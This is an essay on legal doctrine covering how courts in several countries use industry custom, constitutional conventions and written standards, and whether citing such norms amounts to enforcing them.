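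In practice, both sides of the comparison are hard to calculate, because judges and juries seldom have reliable probabilities and may disagree about how to put a price on a death. Hemel notes the scholar Richard Wright's objection that courts rarely cite the formula and even more rarely use it. But the formula does explain why universal neglect need not excuse anyone, since conduct that is careless when one company does it is still careless when 49 others do it too.

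### The case for deferring to custom, and the case against

One argument for deference is that people in a trade usually know more about it than a court does. A jury sees one accident in hindsight and may overlook what a precaution would cost in the thousands of cases where nothing goes wrong. It is also easier for a business to find out what its competitors do than to predict what a jury will later think reasonable. In *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe*, Epstein wrote that he still defends custom across a wide range of tort and contract cases.

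The professors William Landes and Richard Posner, whom Hemel quotes, argued on economic grounds that it was "impossible to understand" why a safety device would not be customary if it benefited customers by much more than it cost. A tug owner who installed radios could charge more for towing, because customers would lose fewer cargoes. If customers will not pay for a precaution, this suggests that it is not worth the money to the people it protects.

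Posner later became a judge and wrote the Seventh Circuit's opinion in *Rodi Yachts Incorporated v. National Marine Incorporated* (1993). He accepted Hand's principle for victims who have no actual or potential contract with the industry. Customers who fear an accident can go elsewhere or demand a lower price, so a business has to consider their safety even if no court would ever make it pay, but strangers have no such influence. Posner suggested that where the potential victims are customers, negligence law should mainly ensure that businesses meet the industry's customary standard of care.

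The family upstairs from the gas heater is in the stranger's position, because they did not choose the heater and the rental company gains nothing by protecting them. If the law also treats the industry's practice as a defence, the company has no financial reason to fit the alarm, and the practice will probably continue. The tenant who rented the heater could ask for a safer one, but she is unlikely to pay extra for it unless she knows about the danger.

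Hemel argues that the businesses themselves may not know either. In his model, a tug without a radio faces expected losses of 10 (a 1 in 100 chance of losing property worth 1,000). A radio costs 7 and is equally likely to cut these losses by 9 or by 1, so its expected benefit is 5 and the owner does not buy it. The owner could spend 2 to find out which figure is correct. But even if the owner had to pay for every accident, it would be cheaper not to investigate, because the total expected cost would be 11 with the investigation and 10 without it.

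For a fleet of 100 tugs with different owners, the same information would be worth 100, but each owner would prefer that someone else pay for it. A lawsuit gives someone a reason to find out, since a cargo owner who has lost 1,000 will spend 2 on an expert. Once the court publishes its decision, the whole trade can use the answer. In the heater example, each company would see an accident about once in 50 years, too rarely to learn much from experience.

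Hemel concedes that most cases settle and that judges and juries make mistakes. His argument is also weaker for an industry with only a few large firms, since each would gain enough from the research to do it alone. Still, he gives a plausible reason why sensible people might neglect a worthwhile precaution, which Landes and Posner said they could not understand.

Another objection is that custom favours technology already in use. Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein argue in *Torts and Innovation* that using custom as the benchmark for liability in effect taxes innovators and subsidises those who copy conventional technology. A company that adopts a new method cannot point to common practice if something goes wrong, even if its method is safer on average. The problem remains when courts treat custom only as evidence, though the company can then at least try to prove that its method was better.

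### A custom that counts against the defendant

The defendants so far have mostly relied on custom to excuse themselves, but claimants can use it too. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a tenant in New York was getting out of the bath when its glass door shattered and badly injured him. The door was ordinary glass but looked the same as tempered safety glass. He sued his landlords, and a jury awarded him $240,000. An intermediate court threw out the claim, and he appealed to New York's highest court. Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters* reprints the opinion by Judge Jacob Fuchsberg.

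The tenant's lawyers proved the custom in several ways. An expert testified that builders had been using shatterproof materials for bathroom enclosures since the early 1950s, and that the door no longer met accepted safety standards by the time of the accident in 1976. Safety organisations and the federal government had published warnings about ordinary glass. The landlords' manager agreed that since at least 1965, landlords who had to install shower glass had customarily used plastic or safety glass.

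Fuchsberg held that this was enough for a jury to find the landlords negligent. The custom had to be well enough defined that someone in the business would know about it, or would be careless not to, but it did not have to be universal. In *Con-Stan*, about a dozen exceptions helped defeat the argument that a custom was a contract term. A negligence claim can succeed despite more exceptions, because the claimant is not asking the court to presume that the defendant agreed to anything.

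However, besides finding that the custom existed and that the landlords had ignored it, the jury had to find that the custom was reasonable and that ignoring it was unreasonable in the circumstances. Customs vary in quality, and some have little to do with safety. The manager had described what landlords did when they installed glass, so the parties could still dispute whether a careful landlord would also replace an old door that nobody had complained about.

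So the court recognised the custom and used it as evidence, but did not enforce it in Ahmed and colleagues' sense. Even if the breach of custom was clear, the jurors could have found for the landlords if they thought safety glass was an excessive precaution. A landlord who ignored the custom without injuring anybody would have owed nothing. Mitchell and Coxe had come closer to letting the custom itself define the legal duty.

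Fuchsberg ordered a new trial rather than immediately restoring the tenant's $240,000 award. The trial judge had let the jury hear about New York statutes that required safety glass in bathroom enclosures installed from July 1973. Those statutes did not apply to the tenant's older door, and hearing about them might have influenced the jury. The landlords had broken no statute, but the claim based on custom could still go ahead.

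The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises American case law in publications called Restatements. Judges do not have to follow them but often do. Under section 13 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* on physical and emotional harm, complying with the custom of the community, or of others in similar circumstances, is evidence that a defendant was not negligent, but a jury may still find negligence. Departing from custom in a way that increases the risk is evidence of negligence, but a jury does not have to find it. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) found that American courts treat written standards in much the same way.

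### Doctors and other professionals

Courts have deferred much more to professional custom, above all in medicine. In England the leading case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam agreed to have electroconvulsive therapy for depression at a London hospital in 1954. The treatment caused violent muscle spasms that fractured his pelvis. The doctor had not warned him of the risk, given him a relaxant drug, or had him restrained beyond support for his chin and shoulders. Expert witnesses disagreed about all three decisions. Some doctors routinely used relaxants, while others thought the drugs carried dangers of their own.

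The judge, McNair, told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice accepted as proper by "a responsible body of medical men skilled in that particular art", even if other doctors would have acted differently. The jury found for the hospital. In one respect this test protects a defendant even more than *Titus* did, because a doctor can follow the practice of a responsible minority instead of the usual one. English courts extended the test to other skilled professions, but in 2015 the UK Supreme Court decided that it should no longer govern what doctors must tell patients about risks.

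Courts defer in this way because a judge or jury without medical training is badly placed to choose between two schools of medical opinion. But McNair's word "responsible" left open who decides whether a body of opinion qualifies. If other doctors decide, the profession sets its own legal standard, which Hand said no trade may do.

The House of Lords addressed this in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, decided in November 1997 and reported in 1998. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing difficulties. A nurse twice called a senior doctor, who did not come. Patrick then stopped breathing, his heart stopped, and he suffered severe brain damage. The health authority admitted that the doctor should have come or sent somebody. But she said that if she had come, she would not have put a tube into his windpipe, which was the only thing that would have saved him. The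 court therefore had to decide whether leaving out the tube would have been negligent. Five experts for the family said that any competent doctor would have used it, and three for the health authority disagreed.

Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a judge does not have to accept a practice just because genuine experts support it. The judge must be satisfied that their opinion has a logical basis, and in particular that they weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. He expected judges to reject the view of competent medical experts on this ground only rarely. He did not reject it in Patrick's case, so the family lost. Inserting the tube had risks of its own for a small child, and Patrick had seemed to recover quickly after each earlier episode.

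Browne-Wilkinson cited a 1984 appeal from Hong Kong as an example of a practice that fails the test. Almost every firm there that acted for a mortgage lender handed over the money in return for a promise from the borrower's solicitor to deliver the signed documents later. When one borrower's solicitor disappeared with the money, the judges held that the lender's solicitors had been negligent, because the danger was obvious and simple precautions would have avoided it. A judge can see that danger without special training, but deciding whether to put a tube into a two-year-old's windpipe takes medical knowledge that a judge does not have.

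## Constitutional conventions in court, 1885 to 2019, and whether citing a rule enforces it

Judges in contract and negligence cases have seldom had to explain whether they were enforcing a custom or only using it as evidence. Constitutional lawyers have argued over the distinction since the nineteenth century, because many rules about who governs a country are not law, and a court that enforced them could end up choosing the government.

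The argument starts with Albert Venn Dicey, an Oxford professor whose *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885) divided the rules of the British constitution into laws and conventions. Courts enforced the laws, whether enacted by Parliament or developed by judges, but not the conventions, which mostly governed how ministers and the Crown used their legal powers. For example, a monarch may legally refuse to approve a bill that Parliament has passed, but by convention always approves it. On this view, an official can act unconstitutionally without breaking the law.

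Dicey also tried to explain why officials obey rules that no court will enforce. He suggested that anyone who broke a convention would sooner or later have to break a law too. If a government did not summon Parliament for over a year, the annual legislation that authorised the army would expire, and the government would be keeping soldiers illegally. The Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule argues in *Conventions in Court* that Dicey gave no convincing reason to think this happens in general. A minister who ought to resign can stay in office without breaking any law, and only colleagues, opponents and voters can punish him for it.

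### Proving that a convention exists

To decide whether a disputed convention exists, judges have mostly used a test from Ivor Jennings's *The Law and the Constitution*. Jennings asked what the precedents are, whether the people involved in them believed that a rule bound them, and whether there is a reason for the rule. Ahmed and colleagues point out that courts in Britain, Canada and India have used it.

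The first two questions come close to Hart's account of a social rule, which requires both regular behaviour and acceptance that the behaviour is obligatory. Vermeule gives an American example of regular behaviour without that acceptance. The President pardons a turkey every Thanksgiving, but no sensible person would be outraged if a President stopped. By contrast, people accepted as a rule that no President should serve more than two terms, because George Washington had stepped down after his second. Franklin Roosevelt broke that convention by winning a third term in 1940.

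Vermeule thinks the third question is a mistake. People often need a fixed rule because they cannot agree on which arrangement would be best, and a judge who asks whether there is a good reason for the rule reopens that disagreement. The problem is less serious if the judge asks only what reason officials have given.

### British courts from Carltona to the Crossman diaries

*Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) was about the wartime requisition of a factory. A civil servant had made the decision, although the law gave the power to the minister. The Court of Appeal held that an official's act counts in law as the minister's own, partly because by convention the minister answers to Parliament for whatever the department does. The court used the convention to develop a general rule of law, but did not enforce it, since nobody had broken it. The factory's owners lost partly because of this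 convention, though no court would have enforced it for them if the minister had refused to answer Parliament's questions.

Litigants who asked judges to act on a breach of convention lost. In 1963 the Privy Council, the London court that heard appeals from much of the Commonwealth, considered the dismissal of Akintola, the Premier of Western Nigeria. The Governor had acted after a majority of the regional assembly wrote that they no longer supported Akintola. Akintola argued that by convention only a vote in the assembly could show that he had lost its support. The judges saw force in the argument but said that they could not turn the convention into a legal duty.

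*Madzimbamuto v Lardner-Burke* (1968) concerned Rhodesia, whose white minority government had declared independence from Britain three years earlier. The British Parliament had legislated for the territory without its consent, contrary to convention. The Privy Council recognised the convention but refused to nullify a statute for breaching it, holding that Acts of Parliament would be valid even if many people thought it improper to pass them.

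In 1975 the British government went to court over a broken convention. Richard Crossman had served in Harold Wilson's Cabinet from 1964 to 1970 and kept a diary that recorded its arguments in detail. By convention ministers keep these discussions secret so that they can defend the government's decisions together in public. Crossman died in 1974, and his executors decided to publish the diary. According to *A Classic Case in Public Law* (University of London, 2014), by the constitutional lawyer Colin Munro, one of the executors was Michael Foot, who was a Cabinet minister when the case was heard. The government asked the court for an injunction to stop publication. The University of Warwick's *The Crossman Affair* describes this as the first time a British government had gone to court to block a minister's memoirs.

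An expert witness, Professor William Wade, told the court that a true convention was "an obligation founded in conscience only". The judge, Lord Widgery, agreed that the Attorney-General would be in difficulty if he relied on the convention alone. But the Attorney-General also relied on the law of confidence, which can stop people from disclosing information they received on the understanding that they would keep it secret. Until then, litigants had mainly used it to protect trade secrets and other commercial information. Widgery accepted that ministers' shared understanding about Cabinet secrecy could create the same kind of legal duty.

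He still refused the injunction. He said in *Attorney-General v Jonathan Cape Ltd* that the Attorney-General had to show that publication would breach a confidence, that the public interest required the court to restrain it, and that no competing public interest was more compelling. The Cabinet meetings described in the first volume had taken place about ten years earlier. The Spectator's *A judgement for more open government* noted that there had been three general elections since, and that another judge might have thought five years long enough or twenty too short.

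Although the government lost, the Attorney-General later told the House of Commons that he had achieved the basic principle he was seeking (Hansard, *Crossman Diaries*). He had a point, since ministers now had a legal duty to keep recent Cabinet discussions secret. King's College London's *Case Comment* concludes that Widgery used existing common law to serve the convention's purpose and did not give the convention legal force. An official committee then recommended that former ministers submit their memoirs to the Cabinet Secretary for up to 15 years after the events. The government dealt with the problem in practice by putting this recommendation into the Ministerial Code, which is also not law.

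### The Canadian Supreme Court gives its opinion

In 1981 the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide whether a convention existed even though no legal question depended on the answer. At that time, most changes to Canada's constitution could be made only by the British Parliament, which enacted them at the Canadian Parliament's request. The federal government wanted to transfer this power to Canada, a process called patriation, and was prepared to send the request without the provinces' agreement.

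Of the sixteen constitutional amendments made by 1964, six affected relations between the federal government and the provinces, and the federal government had obtained the provinces' approval before each one. The judges considered separately whether law and convention required it to do so. They held by seven votes to two that the law did not require the provinces' consent. Using Jennings's test, they also held, by six votes to three, that a convention required "a substantial degree of provincial consent".

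The opinion, *Resolution to amend the Constitution* (1981), is usually known as the Patriation Reference. In it, the judges insisted that they were not enforcing the convention. Politicians who broke a convention might lose an election or their jobs, but courts had no formal penalty to impose. The federal government could legally have sent its request to London the next day.

Canada's federal government had agreed to wait for the Supreme Court's judgment. Afterwards it went back to the provinces, changed its plan and won the support of all but Quebec, nine out of ten. The British Parliament passed the necessary legislation in 1982.

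### Indian judges and the appointment of judges

The Supreme Court of India went further than Canada's in the *Second Judges Case* (1993). India's constitution requires the executive to "consult" the Chief Justice before appointing senior judges, and the case was about whether the executive had to accept the Chief Justice's opinion. Justice Kuldip Singh applied Jennings's test and found an established convention that the executive had to accept it. He could not see how the Canadian court could call an act unconstitutional and then allow it. He wrote that once a court had established that a convention existed, the convention was part of constitutional law and courts could enforce it like any other part.

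Three of the nine judges explicitly endorsed his account of conventions, and none contradicted it. After the case, the collegium, a group of the most senior judges, controlled appointments.

In 2014 India's Parliament amended the constitution to replace the collegium with a National Judicial Appointments Commission (NJAC), whose members would include the law minister and two "eminent persons" as well as judges. Indian courts hold that Parliament cannot amend away the constitution's "basic structure". In the *NJAC* case (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the amendment because it would have undermined the conventions that gave judges the decisive say in appointments. The court went further than the Canadian judges, who had only described a convention.

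Ahmed and colleagues tentatively conclude that some conventions have become law in India, meaning that judges now treat political custom itself as a source of law. This is different from Parliament copying the content of a convention into a statute, which happens fairly often. They rely on four Supreme Court cases in which judges either enforced conventions or said they would, and they admit that four is a borderline number.

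The Indian cases are not entirely clear examples of enforcement. In 1993 the judges were interpreting the word "consult", and courts everywhere use conventions to interpret legal texts. By 2015 they also had their own precedent to apply. The convention they upheld gave power to judges, so the court had an interest in upholding it.

### Three British cases, 2012 to 2019

British courts continued to use conventions in the meantime. In *Evans v Information Commissioner* (2012), a tribunal had to decide whether the public could see letters in which Prince Charles had urged policies on government ministers. That depended on whether disclosure was in the public interest, and the tribunal thought that disclosure would not be if it undermined a convention. A convention allowed the heir to the throne to learn about the business of government. The tribunal used Jennings's test to decide how far this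 convention extended, found that it did not cover lobbying for his own views, and ordered the letters released.

In *Miller* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that ministers needed an Act of Parliament before they could notify the European Union that Britain was leaving. The Scottish and Welsh governments asked the court to rule that such an Act would also require the consent of the devolved legislatures. They relied on the Sewel convention, under which the Westminster Parliament does not normally legislate on devolved matters without that consent. Parliament had written the convention into the Scotland Act, but the judges held that this only acknowledged it and did not make it enforceable. They described themselves as "neither the parents nor the guardians of political conventions" and declined to rule on what this one required.

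In *Miller*, the judges declined to rule on the scope of the Sewel convention. They were more cautious than the Canadian judges in the Patriation Reference, who ruled on what a convention required, although they did not say how many provinces would amount to "a substantial degree" of consent. *Miller* can be reconciled with *Evans*, because the tribunal in *Evans* needed to know the scope of the convention to apply the Freedom of Information Act. In *Miller*, once the judges had decided that the words in the Scotland Act created no legal duty, no legal question depended on the convention's scope.

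Two years later, the Supreme Court decided *Miller No 2*. The Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, had advised the Queen to suspend Parliament for five weeks in the run-up to Britain's departure from the EU. The court held that the suspension was unlawful and had no effect, because a Prime Minister cannot use this power to stop Parliament from making laws or supervising the government unless he has a reasonable justification. It derived this limit from two constitutional principles, the sovereignty of Parliament and the government's accountability to it, and said almost nothing about conventions.

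Perry argues in *Enforcing Principles, Enforcing Conventions* that the court enforced a convention anyway. He defines a principle as a very unspecific norm and a convention as a constitutional norm that exists because of political custom, so a single norm can be both. The court illustrated the principle of accountability by noting that ministers answer questions in Parliament and appear before its committees, and that Parliament can examine the detailed regulations they make. These are facts about what politicians do and think they ought to do. Perry argues that no statute or line of court decisions created the principle, and that moral facts alone could not have created it, so it must come from political custom.

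Mark Elliott, whom Perry quotes, thinks the court enforced a deeper principle, that a parliamentary government must be open to scrutiny. In his view, the conventions about ministers' conduct are particular applications of that principle, and a court can enforce the principle without enforcing the conventions. Wheatle and Masterman, in *The Legal and Political Dimensions of Unwritten Constitutional Norms and Principles*, also reject the charge that the court turned a political rule into a legal one. They suggest that accountability has always had both a legal and a political side, and that courts and politicians enforce it in different ways.

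Perry's argument also covers only half of the court's reasoning. British judges have long treated the sovereignty of Parliament as law, and the court held that an unlimited power to suspend Parliament would be inconsistent with it. The judges also used political practice as evidence. John Major, a former Prime Minister, gave evidence that he had never known a government to need five weeks to prepare its legislative programme. This helped to show that the government had no reasonable justification for such a long suspension, much as a trade's usual precautions can help to show in a negligence case that a defendant was careless.

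### Should courts enforce conventions?

Vermeule thinks courts should recognise conventions but not enforce them, which he defends as the least bad option. Judges cannot ignore conventions, because modern statutes constantly assume them. His example is a 2010 US Supreme Court case about a board that supervised auditors. The President could not freely dismiss its members, who answered to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. The court objected that the SEC's commissioners were also protected from dismissal, which put two layers of protection between the President and the board. No statute protects the commissioners, so the second layer existed only by convention. Vermeule nevertheless expected that a commissioner who was dismissed without cause and sued on the basis of the convention would lose.

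His main objection to enforcement is that conventions are undemocratic. Citizens who dislike a statute can see who voted for it and ask the legislature to repeal it. Nobody in particular makes a convention, and no institution can repeal one. Often people can change a convention only by breaking it and seeing whether others accept the new practice. If judges enforced conventions, changing them this way would be much harder.

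Vermeule is less worried about the customs judges use to decide what care was reasonable. If judges rely on a bad industry custom, the legislature can override them by statute without being accused of acting improperly. But to override a constitutional convention, the legislature has to behave unconstitutionally and face the political consequences.

In *Enforcing Constitutional Conventions*, Ahmed, Albert and Perry argue that courts should enforce "power-shifting" conventions, using the mildest remedy that will work. These conventions transfer power from the person who holds it in law to somebody who can use it legitimately. The monarch, for instance, has enormous legal powers but by convention uses them only as ministers advise. Ahmed and colleagues agree that courts should leave many other conventions alone. Judges would have to settle the Cabinet's internal quarrels if they enforced the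 rule that ministers support one another in public, and would be doing Parliament's job if they enforced the rule that ministers answer to Parliament.

Ahmed and colleagues also suggest a legal basis for doing so, the English doctrine of legitimate expectations. Under this doctrine, a court can hold a public body to its established practice unless there is a good reason not to. For example, the tax authorities had accepted late claims for relief from the company Unilever for 25 years when they suddenly applied the time limit, and a court ruled that they could not do this without warning. Ahmed and colleagues would extend the doctrine to conventions, though they acknowledge that no court has yet done so.

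Ahmed and colleagues' main example is the Canadian government's legal power to cancel a provincial law within a year. The government had not used this power for more than half a century, and most experts believe that a convention now forbids its use. If a government used it anyway, Ahmed and colleagues would have the court declare that it had broken the convention. If that was not enough, the court could hold the cancellation invalid.

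They answer the democratic objection by saying that judges would be applying politicians' own view of who should have power. Vermeule could reply that politicians are not the public. Another difficulty is that politicians change their minds. India's Parliament had amended the constitution to end the judges' control over appointments, which is fairly strong evidence that it no longer accepted the convention. If courts are supposed to carry out the settled judgment of constitutional actors, it is hard to see why the Indian court should have insisted on one that Parliament had abandoned.

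*Miller No 2* is also awkward for the proposal. If Perry is right, the court enforced a convention about accountability, a type he and his co-authors would leave to politicians. Perhaps the case is an exception, since the judges only made it possible for Parliament to meet and question the Prime Minister, and did not question him on its behalf.

### Can a declaration be enforcement?

Ahmed and colleagues count the Patriation Reference as enforcement, although the Canadian judges denied that it was. As with the Ministerial Code, a declaration works only if the person it concerns is committed to the rule and accepts the ruling on what it requires. The Canadian federal government seems to have met these conditions in 1981, since it waited for the court's opinion and then changed its plan to bring it closer to what the court had described.

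They also argue that a court faces a dilemma when it gives advice on a convention. If politicians treat the advice as settling what they must do, the court has enforced the convention, and if politicians ignore the advice, it was pointless.

I don't think the dilemma works, because there is a third possibility.

 

Politicians may accept the court's account of the convention and still break it, knowing that voters and opponents will now be sure that they have. Vermeule describes recognition in roughly this way. Political rivals often cooperate only as long as each can tell whether the other is keeping to the bargain. An impartial ruling is useful even if nobody feels obliged to obey it, because everyone learns from it at the same time what counts as a breach and can then decide whether to retaliate.

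Ahmed and colleagues could answer that a politician who suffers politically for breaking a convention has not broken it with impunity, so their definition still applies. But then the same declaration would be enforcement if the public cared and only commentary if it did not. The Canadian judges seem instead to have made it easier for others to enforce the convention. They gave an authoritative statement of what the government owed the provinces and the public, who supplied the pressure.

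### Three questions for telling enforcement from use

Three questions help to distinguish a court that enforces a non-legal norm from one that only employs it:

1. Does breaking the norm bring a remedy by itself, or must the claimant also show that the defendant broke some rule of law?
2. If the norm disappeared but all the other facts stayed the same, would the result change?
3. Does the remedy depend on what the norm required?

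A court that enforces a norm should give the answer "yes" to the first question and usually to the other two.

The New York tenant injured by a shattering bath door was not entitled to a remedy just because his landlords had broken the custom of fitting safety glass. The jury also had to find that they had been careless. The remedy was money for his injuries, and the amount did not depend on the custom. Nobody ordered the landlords to replace their other doors. The answers to the first and third questions are therefore both no.

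The second question is harder. The tenant might have won without the custom, because there were also warnings about ordinary glass and expert evidence on safety standards. In another case, the custom might be the only convincing evidence, and the claim would fail without it. The court would still be using the custom as evidence rather than enforcing it, just as a single eyewitness's evidence can decide a case. It is also hard to imagine the same case without the custom, because other facts would change too. If no landlord had ever fitted safety glass, it might have been expensive or hard to find, which would affect whether the landlords were careless.

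In the Crossman case, the answer to the first question is again no. The Attorney-General needed the law of confidence, and even that did not get him an injunction. Without the convention, the publishers would still have won, but the judge would have laid down a different rule, because the duty of confidence arose from ministers' understanding about secrecy. The answer to the second question therefore depends on whether "the result" means the order or the rule.

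The third question does not apply to the Crossman case because the court granted no remedy. If the diaries had been only a year or two old, Widgery might have granted an injunction lasting until publication could no longer damage the Cabinet's collective responsibility. The convention's purpose would then have influenced the injunction's length, but the court would still have been enforcing a duty of confidence, with limits that judges had set by weighing the public interest.

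The answer is less certain for the Patriation Reference. Nobody had to show that the federal government had broken any law, and the judges had held that it would not break one. If a declaration is a remedy, the threatened breach was enough to obtain one. The declaration would have been different without the convention, and its content came from what the convention required, so all three answers are yes. If a remedy must change someone's legal position, the first answer is no and the third question does not arise. The test cannot settle the disagreement between Ahmed and colleagues and the Canadian judges, but it shows that they disagree about what counts as a remedy.

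In *Miller No 2*, the court gave a powerful remedy that matched the breach, since Parliament could meet again. But the case raises a different difficulty, because the answers to the first two questions depend on which norm the court was enforcing. If accountability to Parliament is a convention, as Perry believes, the court enforced a convention. If it is also a legal principle, or if the sovereignty of Parliament was enough to decide the case, the Prime Minister would have lost even without the convention.

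## Written standards and companies' own policies in negligence, 1960s to 2026

Judges in the convention cases had to work out from precedents and politicians' behaviour whether a rule existed. With a written standard this is mostly unnecessary, because anyone can look up its wording and date. In negligence cases, the argument is usually about how much it should matter that someone followed or ignored the standard.

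In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court considered several kinds of written standard. Dorrence Darling, aged 18, broke his leg playing college football, and the doctor on duty put it in a plaster cast that was too tight. His toes became swollen and dark, and surgeons eventually had to amputate the leg below the knee. His lawyers argued that the hospital should have had enough trained nurses to notice the problem and should have made the doctor consult a specialist. They relied on the state's licensing regulations, a national accreditation body's standards and the hospital's own bylaws. The hospital replied that the court should judge it by what similar hospitals in the area did.

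The court held that the jury could consider all of these documents, along with local practice, but that none of them determined what care the hospital owed. It upheld an award of $150,000, less the $40,000 that the doctor had already paid to settle. In its view, the documents served much the same purpose as evidence of custom. Since then, however, courts have often distinguished between government regulations, industry standards and companies' own rules.

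### What 107 American decisions show

To see how American courts treat written standards in technology cases, Hurwitz and Lu searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", and for the names of standards bodies. They read the results and kept 107 reported decisions in which the standard mattered to the court's reasoning. They summarised the cases, outlined their analysis, and gave this material to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. They asked it to look for further patterns and write a first draft, which they then revised.

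Hurwitz and Lu tried to catch invented material. In one prompt they asked ChatGPT whether it was making anything up, and in another they told it that at least one citation was wrong and asked it to find an example. At least one error seems to have survived. A footnote cites "Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co." as a Michigan decision, but elsewhere the article discusses *Estate of Hicks* and *Church Insurance* as separate cases, from Pennsylvania and New York. The mistake matters a little, because the Pennsylvania court excluded evidence of industry standards and the New York court was willing to admit it in some claims. Hurwitz and Lu published their dataset with the article, so readers can check the cases.

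They mainly find that complying with a standard is almost never conclusive, and that failing to comply is rarely enough on its own to make a defendant liable. They don't count the exceptions. They acknowledge that the sample is not comprehensive, is too small for statistical modelling, and mixes jurisdictions with different rules. It also leaves out unreported cases, including most lawsuits that settle early. Still, the finding is consistent with *Darling* and with the Restatement's position on custom, so a larger sample is unlikely to reverse it.

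Hurwitz and Lu were most surprised by how often the parties argued about whether the jury should hear of a standard at all. This may partly reflect the sample, because judges often write opinions to resolve disputes about evidence. But the cases help show why one standard carries more weight than another.

The weight a court gives a written standard can depend on who wrote it. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022), a federal judge in Georgia thought the International Organization for Standardization's standards were trustworthy because of how it develops them. The judge let the jury consider them as one factor but would not instruct it that breaking them was negligent in itself. In a Wisconsin case, by contrast, there was evidence that the committee that wrote a standard did not represent a broad cross-section of those the standard affected. If manufacturers dominate a committee, their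 agreement may show only what they were all willing to pay for.

A standard must also fit the person it is used against. In *Whyte v. Stanley Works* (2003), the defendant wanted to use an engineering society's standard for hammers to argue that nobody could have foreseen how the injured man would use his. The Ohio court excluded the standard because jurors might have thought that it bound him, even though it was private.

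How much a standard's date matters can depend on what the standard is used to prove. A Mississippi court held in *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002) that an electrical standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. But in *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let the claimants use a standard that was published after the scissor lift in the case was made. They used it to show that a more stable design had been feasible, which can be true before anyone realises that the design is needed.

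A witness usually has to explain the standard to the jury. In a case against the golf-cart maker E-Z-GO, a judge excluded an expert's opinion on warnings because the expert had mentioned a safety standard without applying it. Other judges have admitted experts who cited no standard at all, which suggests that judges care more about an expert's reasoning than about whether the expert cites a standard.

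Hurwitz and Lu add that custom is persuasive largely because it reflects what people have learned from experience. A standard for a new technology may be written before most of the accidents its drafters could have learned from, so a court has less reason to defer to it.

### Pennsylvania keeps compliance from the jury

All of this assumes that a jury may hear about the standard. In Pennsylvania, a manufacturer sued for strict product liability generally cannot tell the jury that its product met a standard. Strict liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by its defective product, even if the manufacturer took every possible care.

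Michael Sullivan, a carpenter, fell through a scaffold made by the Werner Company. A jury found that the design was defective and awarded him $2.5 million, according to the first appeal opinion, by Pellegrini (2021). The trial judge had excluded Werner's evidence that the scaffold met an industry standard and federal workplace safety rules. In December 2023 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld that ruling in *Sullivan v. Werner*. According to DLA Piper's *Pennsylvania Supreme Court affirms ban on industry and government standards evidence* (2024), the three justices in the lead opinion thought such evidence would divert the jury from the scaffold itself to the manufacturer's conduct and a standards body's view of the product.

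Pennsylvania's test for a defect can look a lot like a test of conduct. Under one version, the jury asks whether a reasonable person would think the likelihood and seriousness of injury outweighed the cost of preventing it. This is very close to Learned Hand's formula for negligence, where compliance with industry standards is plainly relevant. Todd (2023), in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, dissented partly on this ground, since industry standards can help a jury judge whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. She also thought it unfair that claimants could use a breach of standards to prove a defect while manufacturers could not use compliance to disprove one. According to an outside group's brief that she cited, 46 states admit evidence of compliance with voluntary industry standards in these cases, and only Montana shares Pennsylvania's approach.

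A fourth justice voted with the three because Werner had not built a record showing why the standards were relevant. As DLA Piper notes, the opinion is not binding precedent because it had only three votes, but Pennsylvania judges have continued to follow it. *McDonnell v. MTD Products, Inc* (Bowes, 2026) describes a trial over a lawnmower that badly injured a man's foot when he slipped while mowing down a slope. The trial judge excluded evidence that the mower complied with industry standards and government regulations. The jury found for the manufacturer anyway, and an appeal court upheld the verdict in August 2026.

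The exclusion does not apply to negligence claims, where the jury has to judge the manufacturer's care. Even so, it is a considerable change for the court that decided *Titus*. Following the industry's usual methods was once a complete defence in Pennsylvania, and now a business cannot mention those methods in some claims.

### When a legislature adopts the standard

A legislature can give a written standard much more force than a court would, most directly by making it compulsory. American courts may then apply negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute counts in itself as a failure of reasonable care. The claimant still has to prove that the breach caused the injury, but does not have to persuade the jury that a careful person would have obeyed the statute.

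The standard example is *Martin v. Herzog*, which New York's highest court decided in 1920. A man driving a buggy at night without lights died in a collision with a car. A statute required lights, but the trial judge told the jurors they could treat the missing lights as merely some evidence of carelessness. The higher court held that this instruction was wrong because driving without the lights was negligent unless there was an excuse, and the jury was not free to decide otherwise.

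The doctrine applies only if the statute was meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that occurred. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient sued a man who had treated her without a medical licence. The same New York court held that the jury could not infer negligence from the missing licence, because an unlicensed person can still give careful treatment. Courts can also excuse a violation. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), pedestrians had walked on the side of the road that a statute prohibited, but traffic on the other side was much heavier. The court refused to hold them negligent for choosing the safer side.

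A private standard can acquire this force if a regulator writes it into a regulation or permit. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), one of the cases in Hurwitz and Lu's survey, the judge treated the national safety code for power lines and the electricity company's internal standards as evidence of what care required. But the company had also failed to comply with a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and this supported a finding of negligence per se. Once a standard becomes a condition of a permit, a court that enforces it is enforcing the law.

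Obeying a statute does not usually rule out a finding of negligence, because the statute sets a minimum and reasonable care may require more. Legislatures sometimes change this. Michigan protected manufacturers of federally approved drugs from liability, with certain exceptions. Texas gave carmakers that meet federal safety standards a presumption in their favour, which a claimant can rebut by proving that the standard was inadequate.

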